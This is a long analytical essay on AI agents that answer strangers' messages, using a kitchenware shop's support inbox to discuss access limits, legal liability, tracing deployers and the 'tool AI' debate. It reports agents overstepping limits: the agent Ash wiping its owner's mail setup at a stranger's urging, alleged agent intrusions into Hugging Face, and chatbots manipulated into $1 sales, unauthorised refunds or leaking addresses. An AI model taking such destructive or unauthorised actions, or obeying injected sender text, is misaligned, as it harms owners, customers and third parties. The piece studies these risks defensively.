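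People with a good claim may also write from an address that isn't in the order records. Someone who received the teapot as a gift, for example, would count as a stranger. If two of the five daily emails from unknown addresses came from such people or from customers using a second account, the agent would hand those two, 4% of the day's emails, to the owner, which seems tolerable. A link in the order confirmation could reduce that share, because a buyer could pass the link on with the gift.

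The refund tool always returns money to the card that paid, which makes mistakes about the sender's identity less serious. An impostor who gets a refund on somebody else's order gains nothing, although the shop loses the money. If the agent could pay into any bank account, the owner would need much better evidence of who was writing.

Someone who steals an account also gains its trust level. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments count as "approved". GitHub (2026) reported in July that attackers were using compromised credentials to add malicious workflows to projects. When GitHub holds a suspicious run, it accepts approval only from someone logged in through the website, which should stop an attacker who has stolen only an access key. This is a reason for the shop to keep *D* small. If even the owner's emails can't change where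 refunds go, a thief with his password can't do so by email either.

Strict filters work badly when the agent exists to serve strangers. A project that hides everything below "approved" from its agent also hides most of its users' bug reports. For such agents, restricting what a run can do, as the low-water mark does, makes more sense than restricting what it can read. The drawback is that nearly every run in a support inbox includes a customer's text and therefore has only a customer's permissions, so a person has to handle anything that needs more.

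How much protection the rule gives, and how much useful work it prevents, is still mostly a matter of judgement. GitHub explains its settings in detail but gives no figures for attacks stopped or honest reports hidden. Its software logs each item it removes and counts them for every run, so maintainers can measure the loss in their own projects and adjust the level. The closest measurement of protection is Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment with forwarded messages, in which one added sentence prevented most of GPT-5.2's unauthorised emails. That sentence was only an instruction to the model, but a limit in software would have stopped the rest too, provided every email had to pass through it.

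Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should cover both what an agent did and which unauthorised actions it could still have taken. Two refund agents might each handle a thousand test emails without a mistake, even though one can refund only the sender's own order and the other can refund any order on file. A test of behaviour alone would give them the same score, but a persistent sender could do far more damage with the second.

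## Who is legally responsible for an action a stranger set off

Software limits reduce what a stranger can get an agent to do, but they won't prevent every wrong refund, false statement or leak. Courts have rarely had to decide who bears the loss when a language model acts on a stranger's message. Most of the relevant law comes from older disputes about ticket machines, trading programs and unlocked doors, and it differs between countries.

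UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, distinguishes attribution from liability. Attribution links an action to a person instead of to the machine. Liability concerns what follows from that link, such as a duty to pay damages. A refund issued by a shop's agent can therefore be the shop's action even if the shop is entitled to get the money back.

### Contracts with people the deployer has never met

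In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1970 English Court of Appeal case, Francis Thornton drove up to an automatic car park in London, where a light turned green and a machine issued a ticket. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was badly hurt on the premises, and the company relied on that condition.

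Lord Denning reasoned that the company had made its offer by presenting the machine as ready for customers, and that Thornton had accepted by driving up to it. The ticket came after the contract was made, so its conditions were not part of it. The other two judges also found for Thornton, mainly because the company had not done enough to draw his attention to such an unusual condition.

In Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking, the company had a contract with Thornton even though nobody there knew he had arrived. A shop that lets an agent accept orders by email is in much the same position. The ruling also suggests that a disclaimer at the bottom of the agent's reply, such as "AI wrote this message and we are not bound by it", may come too late if the reply itself completes the sale.

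The car park's machine could offer only one deal, on terms the company had chosen. Denning remarked that a customer might swear at the machine and it would remain unmoved. A customer who argues with a language model, however, may well get it to offer different terms.

American legislators covered more flexible software in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) allows two programs to make a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A person and a program can also make a contract, for example when the person freely does something they know, or have reason to know, will cause the program to complete the transaction. Because the section gives this only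 as an example, a customer who mistakes the shop's agent for an employee can probably still make a contract with the shop.

Under the Act, unless the parties agree otherwise, the shop receives an email when it enters the inbox the shop uses for such messages, even if nobody knows it is there. If a customer emails to withdraw an order at eight in the evening and the agent opens the inbox at nine the next morning, the shop received the withdrawal the evening before.

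Suppose a customer orders twelve teapots when she means two, and the agent charges her card without asking her to confirm. She can cancel the order if she promptly reports the mistake, follows reasonable instructions for returning the teapots and hasn't benefited from them. The shop bears the risk of her mistake because its agent gave her no chance to correct it. Emailing her to confirm the order would shift most of that risk to her.

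### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, extends this approach to systems that don't always give the same output for the same input. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

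UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited from it. The person need not know about the particular action, and an unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent the action from being attributed to them. In the kitchenware shop, these factors all point to the owner. A customer who writes to the shop also uses the agent in an everyday sense and benefits from a refund, but she didn't deploy the agent and can't change its settings.

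Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an action if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the owner didn't expect it. Suppose a customer writes that the owner has approved a special price, and the agent sells her a $90 pan for $1. She made up the approval, so she knew the owner didn't expect the sale.

It is harder to say whether he could reasonably have expected the sale, because prompt injection is well known and he chose to let strangers write to the agent. But the guide says article 8 also covers interference by third parties, which suggests that knowing about manipulation in general shouldn't remove the protection. The test is whether he could have expected this particular sale, and few owners expect to sell a $90 pan for $1.

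Businesses that trade regularly can agree in advance who is responsible for an agent's actions. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms that companies could use until legislation is passed. The terms would go into framework contracts or the rules of online marketplaces. Someone who emails a business for the first time has agreed to neither, so the default legal rules apply.

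### Whose knowledge counts

Under article 8, whether a sale stands can depend on what a party knew, which is less obvious when a program acted for it. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. B2C2 traded by program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, B2C2's program sold ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

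Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. That argument depended on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had taken part in the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the fallback price in the belief that others would trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

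The majority's reasoning relied on the program being deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing with the same input. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model. The shop's owner wrote the instructions and somebody else trained the model, and neither could have listed what the model would do with every email. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from how they designed and used a system, but left the matter to judges.

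*Quoine* makes little difference when a person manipulates the shop's agent, because that person's own knowledge counts, but it matters more when the sender's agent bargains. If a customer's shopping agent invents the shop owner's approval and buys the $90 pan for $1, and the customer learns of the deal only when the pan arrives, she might not have known of any mistake at the time of the sale under the majority's approach. The "should have known" test in article 8 might still help the shop, since few people believe that a $90 pan costs $1.

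### Promises, false statements and apparent authority

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misled him and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

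The tribunal understood the airline to argue that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to an agent that answers a company's email, since the customer often has no other page in front of them.

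Apparent authority limits when such a promise is binding. A person has apparent authority when their principal's words or actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe that they may act for the principal. American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so judges would have to apply the doctrine to a software agent by analogy. By having the agent answer its support email, the shop gives customers reason to think the agent may refund a cracked teapot. If the agent promises a refund on the thirty-fifth day, contrary to the owner's unpublished thirty-day rule, the customer has a good argument for holding the shop to that promise.

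In December 2023 a visitor got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him an SUV for a dollar and call the offer legally binding. No court ruled on it, but he would have struggled to show that he believed a support chatbot could sell cars at that price.

The outsider's belief must also come from the principal's conduct. If the shop's agent tells a customer that it may approve any refund, that claim alone does not give the agent authority. The researcher who took the display name "Chris" in *Agents of Chaos* also gained no authority, because the real Chris had done nothing to suggest that this person could act for him.

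Software suppliers may share the deployer's responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of job-screening software had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally let the case proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Applicants start each screening by applying, but the dispute is about whether the supplier is legally responsible along with the employers.

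### When a sender means to cause harm

So far, the person who lost out had dealt with the deployer directly. A sender can also use the agent to hurt someone else, for example by tricking it into revealing where another customer lives. The deployer will then want to blame the sender. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, explains when this works. In one example, someone carelessly throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. As the flames are dying down, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns. The stranger caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the chain of causation between the first person's conduct and the harm.

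A customer who mistypes an order number doesn't break the chain of causation, because she doesn't realize her mistake. The agent's decision doesn't break it either, since Hart and Honoré had human acts in mind. So a swindler can't escape blame by pointing out that the agent made the final decision. The swindler would have a better argument if an employee had approved the disclosure knowing all the facts.

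A person can also be legally responsible for harm a stranger causes if they failed in a duty to guard against exactly that kind of act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief came in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because his duty to lock the door was meant to keep thieves out.

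English law limits this duty. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The owners weren't liable, partly because nobody had told them that youths were getting in and lighting fires. Lord Goff found no general duty to stop strangers from causing damage, but he allowed exceptions, such as when someone creates a source of danger that others could foreseeably set off.

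An agent that reads strangers' messages and can open every customer's record looks like such a source of danger, and its deployer has also invited the strangers. In American law, a business that opens its premises to the public must take reasonable care to protect visitors from foreseeable harm by other visitors. The reason for that duty applies to an inbox too, because the business profits from letting people in and can control what they reach. Cline's maintainers had even less excuse than the cinema's owners, because Khan had privately warned them that anyone could exploit their workflow.

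Whether care is reasonable depends partly on its cost. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose one in 10,000 emails leads the shop's agent to reveal another customer's address, and each disclosure does $2,000 of harm on average. At 50 emails a day, the expected harm is about $3,650 a year. If a program that lets the agent open only the sender's own orders costs $500 a year, an owner who doesn't use it is negligent under Hand's test. Few owners know these probabilities, so in practice a court would ask what similar businesses do and which incidents the owner had heard of.

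Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have already made such harm foreseeable. A defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not how it comes about, so an owner can't avoid liability by saying that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. The argument is convincing for leaks of customer data from a support inbox but less so for more unusual outcomes. If "an agent does something unauthorised" counts as one kind of harm, very little would remain unforeseeable.

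Under a California statute that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person was at fault. The shop's owner could therefore blame the swindler, but couldn't use the defence that the agent acted on its own.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. This helps someone harmed by a defective agent that a stranger manipulated, although the directive covers only some types of harm and the shop's owner usually isn't the manufacturer. In 2025 the European Commission decided to withdraw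 its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. Claims against deployers therefore still depend mostly on national law.

Prosecutors can also pursue the developer. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI itself started the agents in the Hugging Face case, during an evaluation, so this lawsuit is unlikely to settle a deployer's liability when a stranger starts an agent.

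### When the sender is liable

A sender who lies to get money from an agent can be guilty of fraud even if no human reads the lie. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a device designed to respond to communications, with or without human intervention. For example, someone who dishonestly reports a crack in an undamaged teapot to gain money commits fraud. The customer who told the agent to refund her eight-month-old frying pan said nothing false, and asking for a refund is not a crime. The owner may be able to recover the money if she knew the payment was a mistake, but she has a much better argument for keeping it if she reasonably took it for a goodwill gesture.

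Sending messages can be an offence. David Lennon, a teenager whose employer had dismissed him, used a program to send the company about five million emails. He argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. In 2006 the English High Court agreed that such consent normally exists, but held that it does not cover emails sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate. Someone who sent the kitchenware shop 20,000 questions about blue teapots to run up its bill would find it hard to argue that its open inbox implied consent.

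Laws against unauthorised access are harder to apply, because the sender never logs in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Access is authorised if somebody entitled to control it consents. An agent isn't a person, so its opening a file probably doesn't count as consent. A sender who tricks the agent into forwarding another customer's records therefore seems to fall under the Act, but one who receives them after asking an innocent question doesn't.

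American federal law offers two ways to hold the sender liable. The first is the ban on accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared this to gates that are either up or down. A program that rejects requests for other people's orders is a gate, but it is doubtful that a sentence in the agent's instructions is one, since the model can ignore it and the sender never sees it. A deployer who enforces limits in software may therefore have a stronger legal claim as well as better protection. The second is the ban on knowingly transmitting information or a command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. It doesn't require the sender to enter the system, so it suits an email that leads an agent to delete files.

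Honest senders will rarely be liable under any of these rules. When a customer mistypes her order number and receives someone else's address, the shop is still responsible. In the European Union, data protection law requires the shop to secure the personal data it holds, no matter whose message caused the leak.

### The mail reset in Agents of Chaos

The first case in *Agents of Chaos* shows that many people could share the blame for an agent's action. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep secret a made-up password she had sent by email. Ash agreed, but then revealed that the secret existed. She asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for that. When she kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting the email account on its own machine, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its mail setup.

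The reset didn't protect the secret, because the email survived on the mail provider's server. Shapira and colleagues describe the loss as the owner's "entire mail server", but the mailbox was intact. Chris, the owner, lost only the local setup and had to reinstall it by hand. Ash had asked the person making the request for confirmation, but never asked Chris.

Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who didn't set access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted shell access, and the model provider whose training made the agent susceptible to this kind of pressure. They don't choose among them, and they note that psychology, philosophy and law would approach the question differently.

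The law excludes the agent from Shapira and colleagues' list of possible responsible parties, because an agent can't own property or pay damages. The agent is an odd entry on that list anyway, since they use "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

If the researcher had been an ordinary outsider rather than part of an agreed experiment, she would be the easiest to blame. She knew that Ash belonged to somebody else, pushed for the deletion and twice approved a step that Ash had described as drastic. She could reply that Ash proposed the reset and seemed free to decide. This apparent-authority argument is weak because Chris had done nothing to suggest that Ash could destroy his set-up to please a stranger. To convict her of damaging a computer, a prosecutor would also need to show that she intended the damage, not just the deletion of her own email.

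Chris was both the deployer and the victim, so the question is how much of his own loss he should bear. A court that reduces damages for a claimant's carelessness could count the missing access controls against him. If the reset had destroyed other people's messages, those people could sue him for the same carelessness.

The developers and the model provider are harder to hold liable. Shapira and colleagues mention product liability, under which a developer pays for harm from a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. OpenClaw is free, open-source software, which the EU directive exempts unless someone supplies it commercially. The model provider could point out that Chris's team chose to give the model a shell. Both defences would be weaker for a paid product that came with broad access switched on.

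### Finding out whose agent it was

A victim can sue or complain only if they know who deployed the agent. Customers of the kitchenware shop know because they wrote to the shop, but someone who receives harassing messages from an unfamiliar account may not. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when it detected the attack on its systems but the traffic didn't identify OpenAI as the source. The link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

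Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent through the company that hosts its language model. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in text the agent will read. The investigator then gives the company the signal and the approximate time. The company searches its logs for sessions containing the signal and finds the account behind them.

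Agents that answer incoming messages are the easiest to trace this way, because the investigator can write to them. If the deployer isn't trying to hide, a random reference code in the message is enough. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model, although some ways of preparing web pages removed codes before they reached it.

A deployer who wants to stay hidden can destroy such codes by rewriting all incoming text before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore use properties of the content, such as an angry tone or a habit of speech. The investigator secretly picks several properties from a list and writes messages that show them. When each marked conversation had five properties and the search had to find at least three, it identified 96.4% of marked conversations and flagged 1.5% of unmarked ones. The conversations were synthetic, so rates in real use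 may differ.

A false match rate of 1.5% is high when many people use the same model. If 10,000 sessions are active in the time window, about 150 innocent ones will match along with the right one. Using nine properties and requiring at least six to match lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. The search gives investigators a list to check, but the list wouldn't be enough to convict anyone or to suspend an account automatically.

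A deployer who knows the full list of possible properties can also rewrite them. In the five-property test, this cut the share of marked conversations that the search found from 96.4% to 19.2%. When nine properties were planted, the search still found 84.7% after rewriting. The rewriting also doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names in them, which would make the agent less useful to its deployer.

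The method doesn't work if the deployer runs the model on their own computers. If the shop's agent runs on a business platform, the model company's log may identify only the platform. Most importantly, the search finds the deployer's account, not the stranger who set off the run. If someone tricks the shop's agent into harassing a customer, the search leads to the shop's owner first. He then needs his own records to show whose email caused it, so he has a selfish reason to keep good logs.

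Blycha and colleagues want to establish legal responsibility before anything goes wrong. They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what authority it acted. They propose an independent registry that links each AI system to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. Organisations would deal only with registered agents, and revoking a registration would end an agent's authority.

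A registry would help a shop that receives orders from other companies' agents, but it would do little about a human swindler who writes from a throwaway address, and malicious deployers would have no reason to register. Blycha and colleagues also consider strict liability, which would make deployers pay even if they had been careful. They warn that without better records and insurance, this could discourage people from using agents at all. The proposal has not had a large practical test, and they list proof that it works among their open questions.

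### Timing, content or authorization

The law gives different weight to timing, content and authorization depending on what is in dispute.

| Question | What mostly decides it | How the other party's conduct can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's contract the deployer's? | Authorization: who put the agent to use | The deal may fail if the other party knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake |
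| When did the deployer receive a message? | Timing: when it entered the inbox | The parties can agree on a different rule |
| Who answers for a false statement by the agent? | Authorization: who presented the agent to the public | The listener must have relied on it reasonably |
| Must the deployer pay for harm to others? | Authorization: who controlled what the agent could do | A deliberate act by the sender can shift the blame, unless the deployer should have guarded against it |
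| Is the sender guilty of fraud or computer misuse? | Content, together with what the sender knew and intended | Consent from the deployer, but not from the agent, is a defence |

Who set the timing of an agent's run rarely affects legal responsibility by itself. A customer who starts a run doesn't become responsible for it, just as Thornton didn't become responsible for the car park's machine by triggering it.

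"Authorization" also means different things in different rows. In contract law, it depends on the power the deployer appears to have given the agent, because outsiders can't see the deployer's private instructions. In criminal law, it depends on whether the sender had permission, which the deployer may have refused even though the agent had the power to act. The agent's sale of the $90 pan for $1 is therefore the shop's action, but the shop may be able to undo it, and the customer who invented the owner's approval may have committed fraud.

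## Is an agent that answers strangers still its deployer's tool?

American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, but both the kitchenware shop's owner and his customer use the shop's agent. The owner set it up to work for him, and the customer with the cracked teapot got $38 from it. Karnofsky used "tool" more narrowly, for a system that leaves the acting to people. The shop's agent could be its owner's tool in the ordinary sense without being safe in the way a tool in Karnofsky's sense is supposed to be.

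### Who asks in the tool argument

According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the idea of tool AI apparently comes from a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the 2012 version, which compares a tool with an agent. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would best achieve some goal. The tool then shows a person the result, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software, and so choose which kind of program to build.

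In Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, the person who asks for the route is also the one who can "consider, use and export or discard" it. He doesn't discuss what happens when different people do these things. His definition also doesn't require anyone to ask, so a program that worked out a route every morning and displayed it on the kitchen wall would still be a tool.

By this definition, Devaney's dealership agent is not a tool, because it sends its own replies. That would be true even if only the dealership's employees could write to it. If Devaney had the agent save its replies as drafts instead of sending them, it would become a tool, even though strangers would still start every run. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the system not carrying out its own suggestions, rather than on who asked.

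He did allow some exceptions. A tool could collect more data through a few simple actions that people had chosen in advance, and they could drop particular steps of human review after seeing that those steps worked. The shop's agent does much the same when it looks up orders. Its owner might also reason that he can stop approving refunds himself after a month without mistakes. But how the agent handled the customers who wrote that month is little evidence of how it would handle someone who writes in order to deceive it.

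Earlier writers had discussed a similar system called an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2012 paper on oracles, assumed an oracle was an agent locked in a box, with goals of its own. Much of the worry about oracles is that such a system might mislead the person asking. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, for example, lists the danger that an oracle might manipulate people into asking it easy questions. When an agent answers a support inbox, the person writing in can also manipulate the agent.

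Bengio and colleagues pay more attention to the asker. Their Scientist AI takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It starts afresh with each query, so two identical queries give the same result. This is meant to stop the system from building up a lasting picture of its own situation, which it would need to pursue hidden goals. The shop's agent does not start afresh if it keeps notes about customers or rereads their earlier emails.

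But the asker could also be software, since one proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check each action another AI system proposes. Bengio and colleagues think this can be safe because the Scientist AI has no goals and can only output probabilities. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it.

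They also warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by writing software that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers and feeds the results into the next question. A message-triggered agent already works much like this. The platform returns the results of each tool call to the model and asks for the next step, and neither the customer nor the owner types any of these questions.

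### Four reasons to wait for a question

None of these writers gives a full list of reasons why waiting for a question should make a system safer, but the Google Maps example suggests four:

- A person decides each time whether to use the system.
- The person who asked looks at the answer before anything happens.
- People have limited time, so they ask a limited number of questions.
- The person who asked suffers if the answer is bad.

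A person's decision to use a system is valuable because that person can judge whether it suits the task. The driver knows what Google Maps does and where she wants to go. In the shop's case, that knowledge is divided between two people. The customer knows about her teapot but may not know that an agent will read her email. The owner knows what the agent can do, but he decided to use it weeks ago and isn't there when she writes. Sometimes nobody decides at all, as when a courier's system sends a notice about a lost parcel.

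Waiting for messages still gives some protection against a powerful system pursuing plans of its own, which was the fear in the debate that Karnofsky joined. The shop's agent doesn't search for customers to refund, and if nobody writes, it does nothing. But the protection disappears if an agent can create its own triggers, as Ash did with its background scripts.

Karnofsky cared most about review by the asker, and this condition fails in a less obvious way. Suppose a customer emails the dealership to ask the price of a car and gets an answer. She can compare the price with others, use it or ignore it, just as a driver can with a route, so for her the system has behaved like a tool. But for the dealership the email is an action, because the dealership has made a statement that it may have to stand by and that nobody there read first. The tribunal in the Air Canada case treated the chatbot's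 answer this way when it held the airline responsible for it.

The customer can't review a refund in advance because the money has already moved by the time she reads about it. The owner could restore some review by approving every refund himself, but then the person reviewing is no longer the person who asked. He knows what the shop wants to pay, but the customer is the one who knows whether the lid is really cracked. The driver using Google Maps knows both what she wants and the relevant facts, at least about her own journey.

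Review also helps only if the reviewer understands the proposal. A reader who commented on Karnofsky's objection imagined a program that works out how to achieve peace on earth and asks its user to press Enter. In that scenario, the user does so, and two years later only crickets are still alive.

Human attention limits how much a person can use an agent. Someone who needs two minutes to ask a question and read the answer can ask 240 questions in an eight-hour day, so the shop's owner would need about 83 working days to put the 20,000 questions about blue teapots to the agent by hand. Attention also limits honest customers, who write about 50 emails a day because few teapots break and writing is a chore, but it doesn't limit someone with a program that sends emails.

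A person who asks many questions also notices when the answers become strange. Most drivers, for example, would stop trusting the app after a third odd route. Each of the shop's 50 correspondents sees only one reply, so none of them can notice that the agent has begun to refund undamaged pans. Only the owner could notice, but he set up the agent so that he wouldn't have to read every email.

A driver who follows a bad route wastes her own time, so she has a reason to ask carefully and ignore a silly answer. When a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund, the shop pays for both the run and the refund. If the agent refunds too much, the customer gains and may see no reason to report the mistake. Other errors do hurt the person asking, as when Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer about his fare, or a third person, as when the agent reveals a stranger's address.

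### The deployer's vending machine

On the simplest view, the agent remains its deployer's tool, just as a vending machine remains the tool of the company that fills it. The company chooses the snacks and prices, keeps the profit and can unplug the machine. Buyers decide when it runs and which snack drops, but nobody considers it the buyers' tool. The owner of the kitchenware shop has the same powers over his agent, and a customer can't gain any of them by sending an email.

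An agent is still its deployer's tool when a stranger misuses it. If someone shakes a vending machine until a can falls out, it is still the company's machine, even though the company didn't sell the can. Likewise, the agent that refunded the old frying pan was the shop's throughout. But the frying pan customer used the same channel as everybody else, while shaking a machine looks nothing like buying from it. She is more like a buyer who discovers that pressing two buttons at once releases a free can. In that case, the company would probably blame the machine as well as the buyer.

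The comparison is less reassuring about safety. A vending machine serves strangers all day but keeps most of the protection that Google Maps has.

| | Google Maps | Vending machine | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person decide each time? | Yes, the driver | Yes, the buyer, who knows it is a machine | Usually the customer, who may not know that an agent will answer |
| Does the asker check the result first? | Yes, before driving | Partly, since the buyer sees the snack and the price | No, if the agent sends replies and refunds by itself |
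| Does human attention limit its use? | Yes | Yes, because somebody has to stand there | Only for messages that people write by hand |
| Who loses most from a mistake? | The driver | Usually the buyer, who pays first | Usually the shop |

Strangers are therefore only part of the problem. The vending machine is safe with them because it offers a few fixed choices, takes the money first and needs a person in front of it. A shop could copy some of this, for example by replacing free-text email with a form that lists the customer's own orders, which would make the comparison fairer.

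### The sender as the user

A different position is that the agent becomes the sender's tool for that run. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's user as any entity, "human or AI, who issues an initial request for the agent's services". In their example, when a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes a request to a specialised medical agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent doesn't become the chatbot's user if it asks for clarification, because it is only responding to a request.

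The medical example suggests that a deployer doesn't make the initial request by setting up the agent. Somebody must have built and configured the medical agent, but Feng and colleagues don't call that person its user. By the same reasoning, the user of the shop's agent on that Tuesday was the customer with the teapot. This agrees with ordinary speech, since a person who makes copies on a library's photocopier uses it without owning it. The run also served the customer's purpose, and it would have had no purpose without her.

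The definition is somewhat hard to apply to inboxes, though. An out-of-office notice starts a run but requests nothing, so that run has no user. A customer who believes she is writing to an employee requests a refund, but it is doubtful that she requests the services of an agent she doesn't know about. The agent may also work against her, as when it protects the shop's money by refusing a refund on the thirty-fifth day, whereas a photocopier doesn't work against the person making copies.

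Naming the customer as the user also changes how autonomous the agent appears. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five roles for the user, ordered from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose the shop's owner approves every refund. If he is the user, he is an approver. If the customer is the user, the owner's approvals don't count as user involvement, and the agent operates almost entirely without its user.

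Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates to show other developers and agents how an agent behaves. For a message-triggered agent, a certificate would need to specify whose involvement it measures. The most useful measure would probably count the involvement of anyone who knows what the agent can do and can stop an action, which in the shop means the owner.

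They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The dealership's agent is similar, because it can do little more than look up prices and answer emails, but nobody watches it work. Removing tools from such an agent makes it less dangerous but doesn't reduce its autonomy.

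### Working for the shop and helping the customer

Calling the agent a tool for both the shop and the customer works well when their interests align, as they do in most refunds. A clerk in a real shop similarly works for the shop and helps its customers. In the teapot case, the shop wants to keep its reputation and the customer wants her $38. But the description doesn't settle whose wishes the agent should follow when their interests conflict.

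*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) draws a more useful distinction between mandate and ownership. A mandate is the authority to act on behalf of a principal, who can revoke it. Ownership means possessing the agent, keeping it running and being able to shut it down. The principal and the owner can be different parties, as when a software company operates an agent that acts for one of its customers. While a mandate is in force, the principal answers for the agent's behaviour. When there is no mandate, the agent's current owner is responsible.

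Suppose the kitchenware shop rents its agent from a software firm, which runs it. The shop's owner is the principal and the firm owns the agent. On Friday he tells the firm that the agent may no longer act for the shop, but the firm forgets to switch it off. On Saturday a customer's email starts a run, and the agent pays her a refund. The agent no longer has a mandate, so on Ferreira's account the firm is responsible. But the customer can't tell that the mandate has ended, so the shop may still owe her the refund under the rule of apparent authority and have to recover the money from the firm.

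The customer who sent the email has neither a mandate nor ownership, and the same is true of the customer with the frying pan. She got the agent to go outside the shop's mandate, but she didn't acquire a mandate of her own. Ferreira's distinction therefore supports the view that the agent stays the deployer's, even if a sender controls what it does on one occasion.

Ferreira also defines "user" differently from Feng and colleagues. For him, the user is an individual who authorizes the agent and is served by it, so the shop's owner is the user. He writes mainly about personal assistants, where the same person usually authorizes the agent, gives it tasks and benefits from its work. A support inbox separates these roles, and neither definition fits it well. Ferreira's paper explains to whom an agent should answer, but it is purely theoretical and reports no tests of whether agents stay within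 their mandates.

### Whether "tool" is still the right word

Others would say that an agent that answers strangers isn't anybody's tool, and on Karnofsky's definition they are right, since it acts. This doesn't depend on recent advances in AI. Another reader of his objection pointed out that people already used agents, such as scripts that check servers and send an email under certain conditions.

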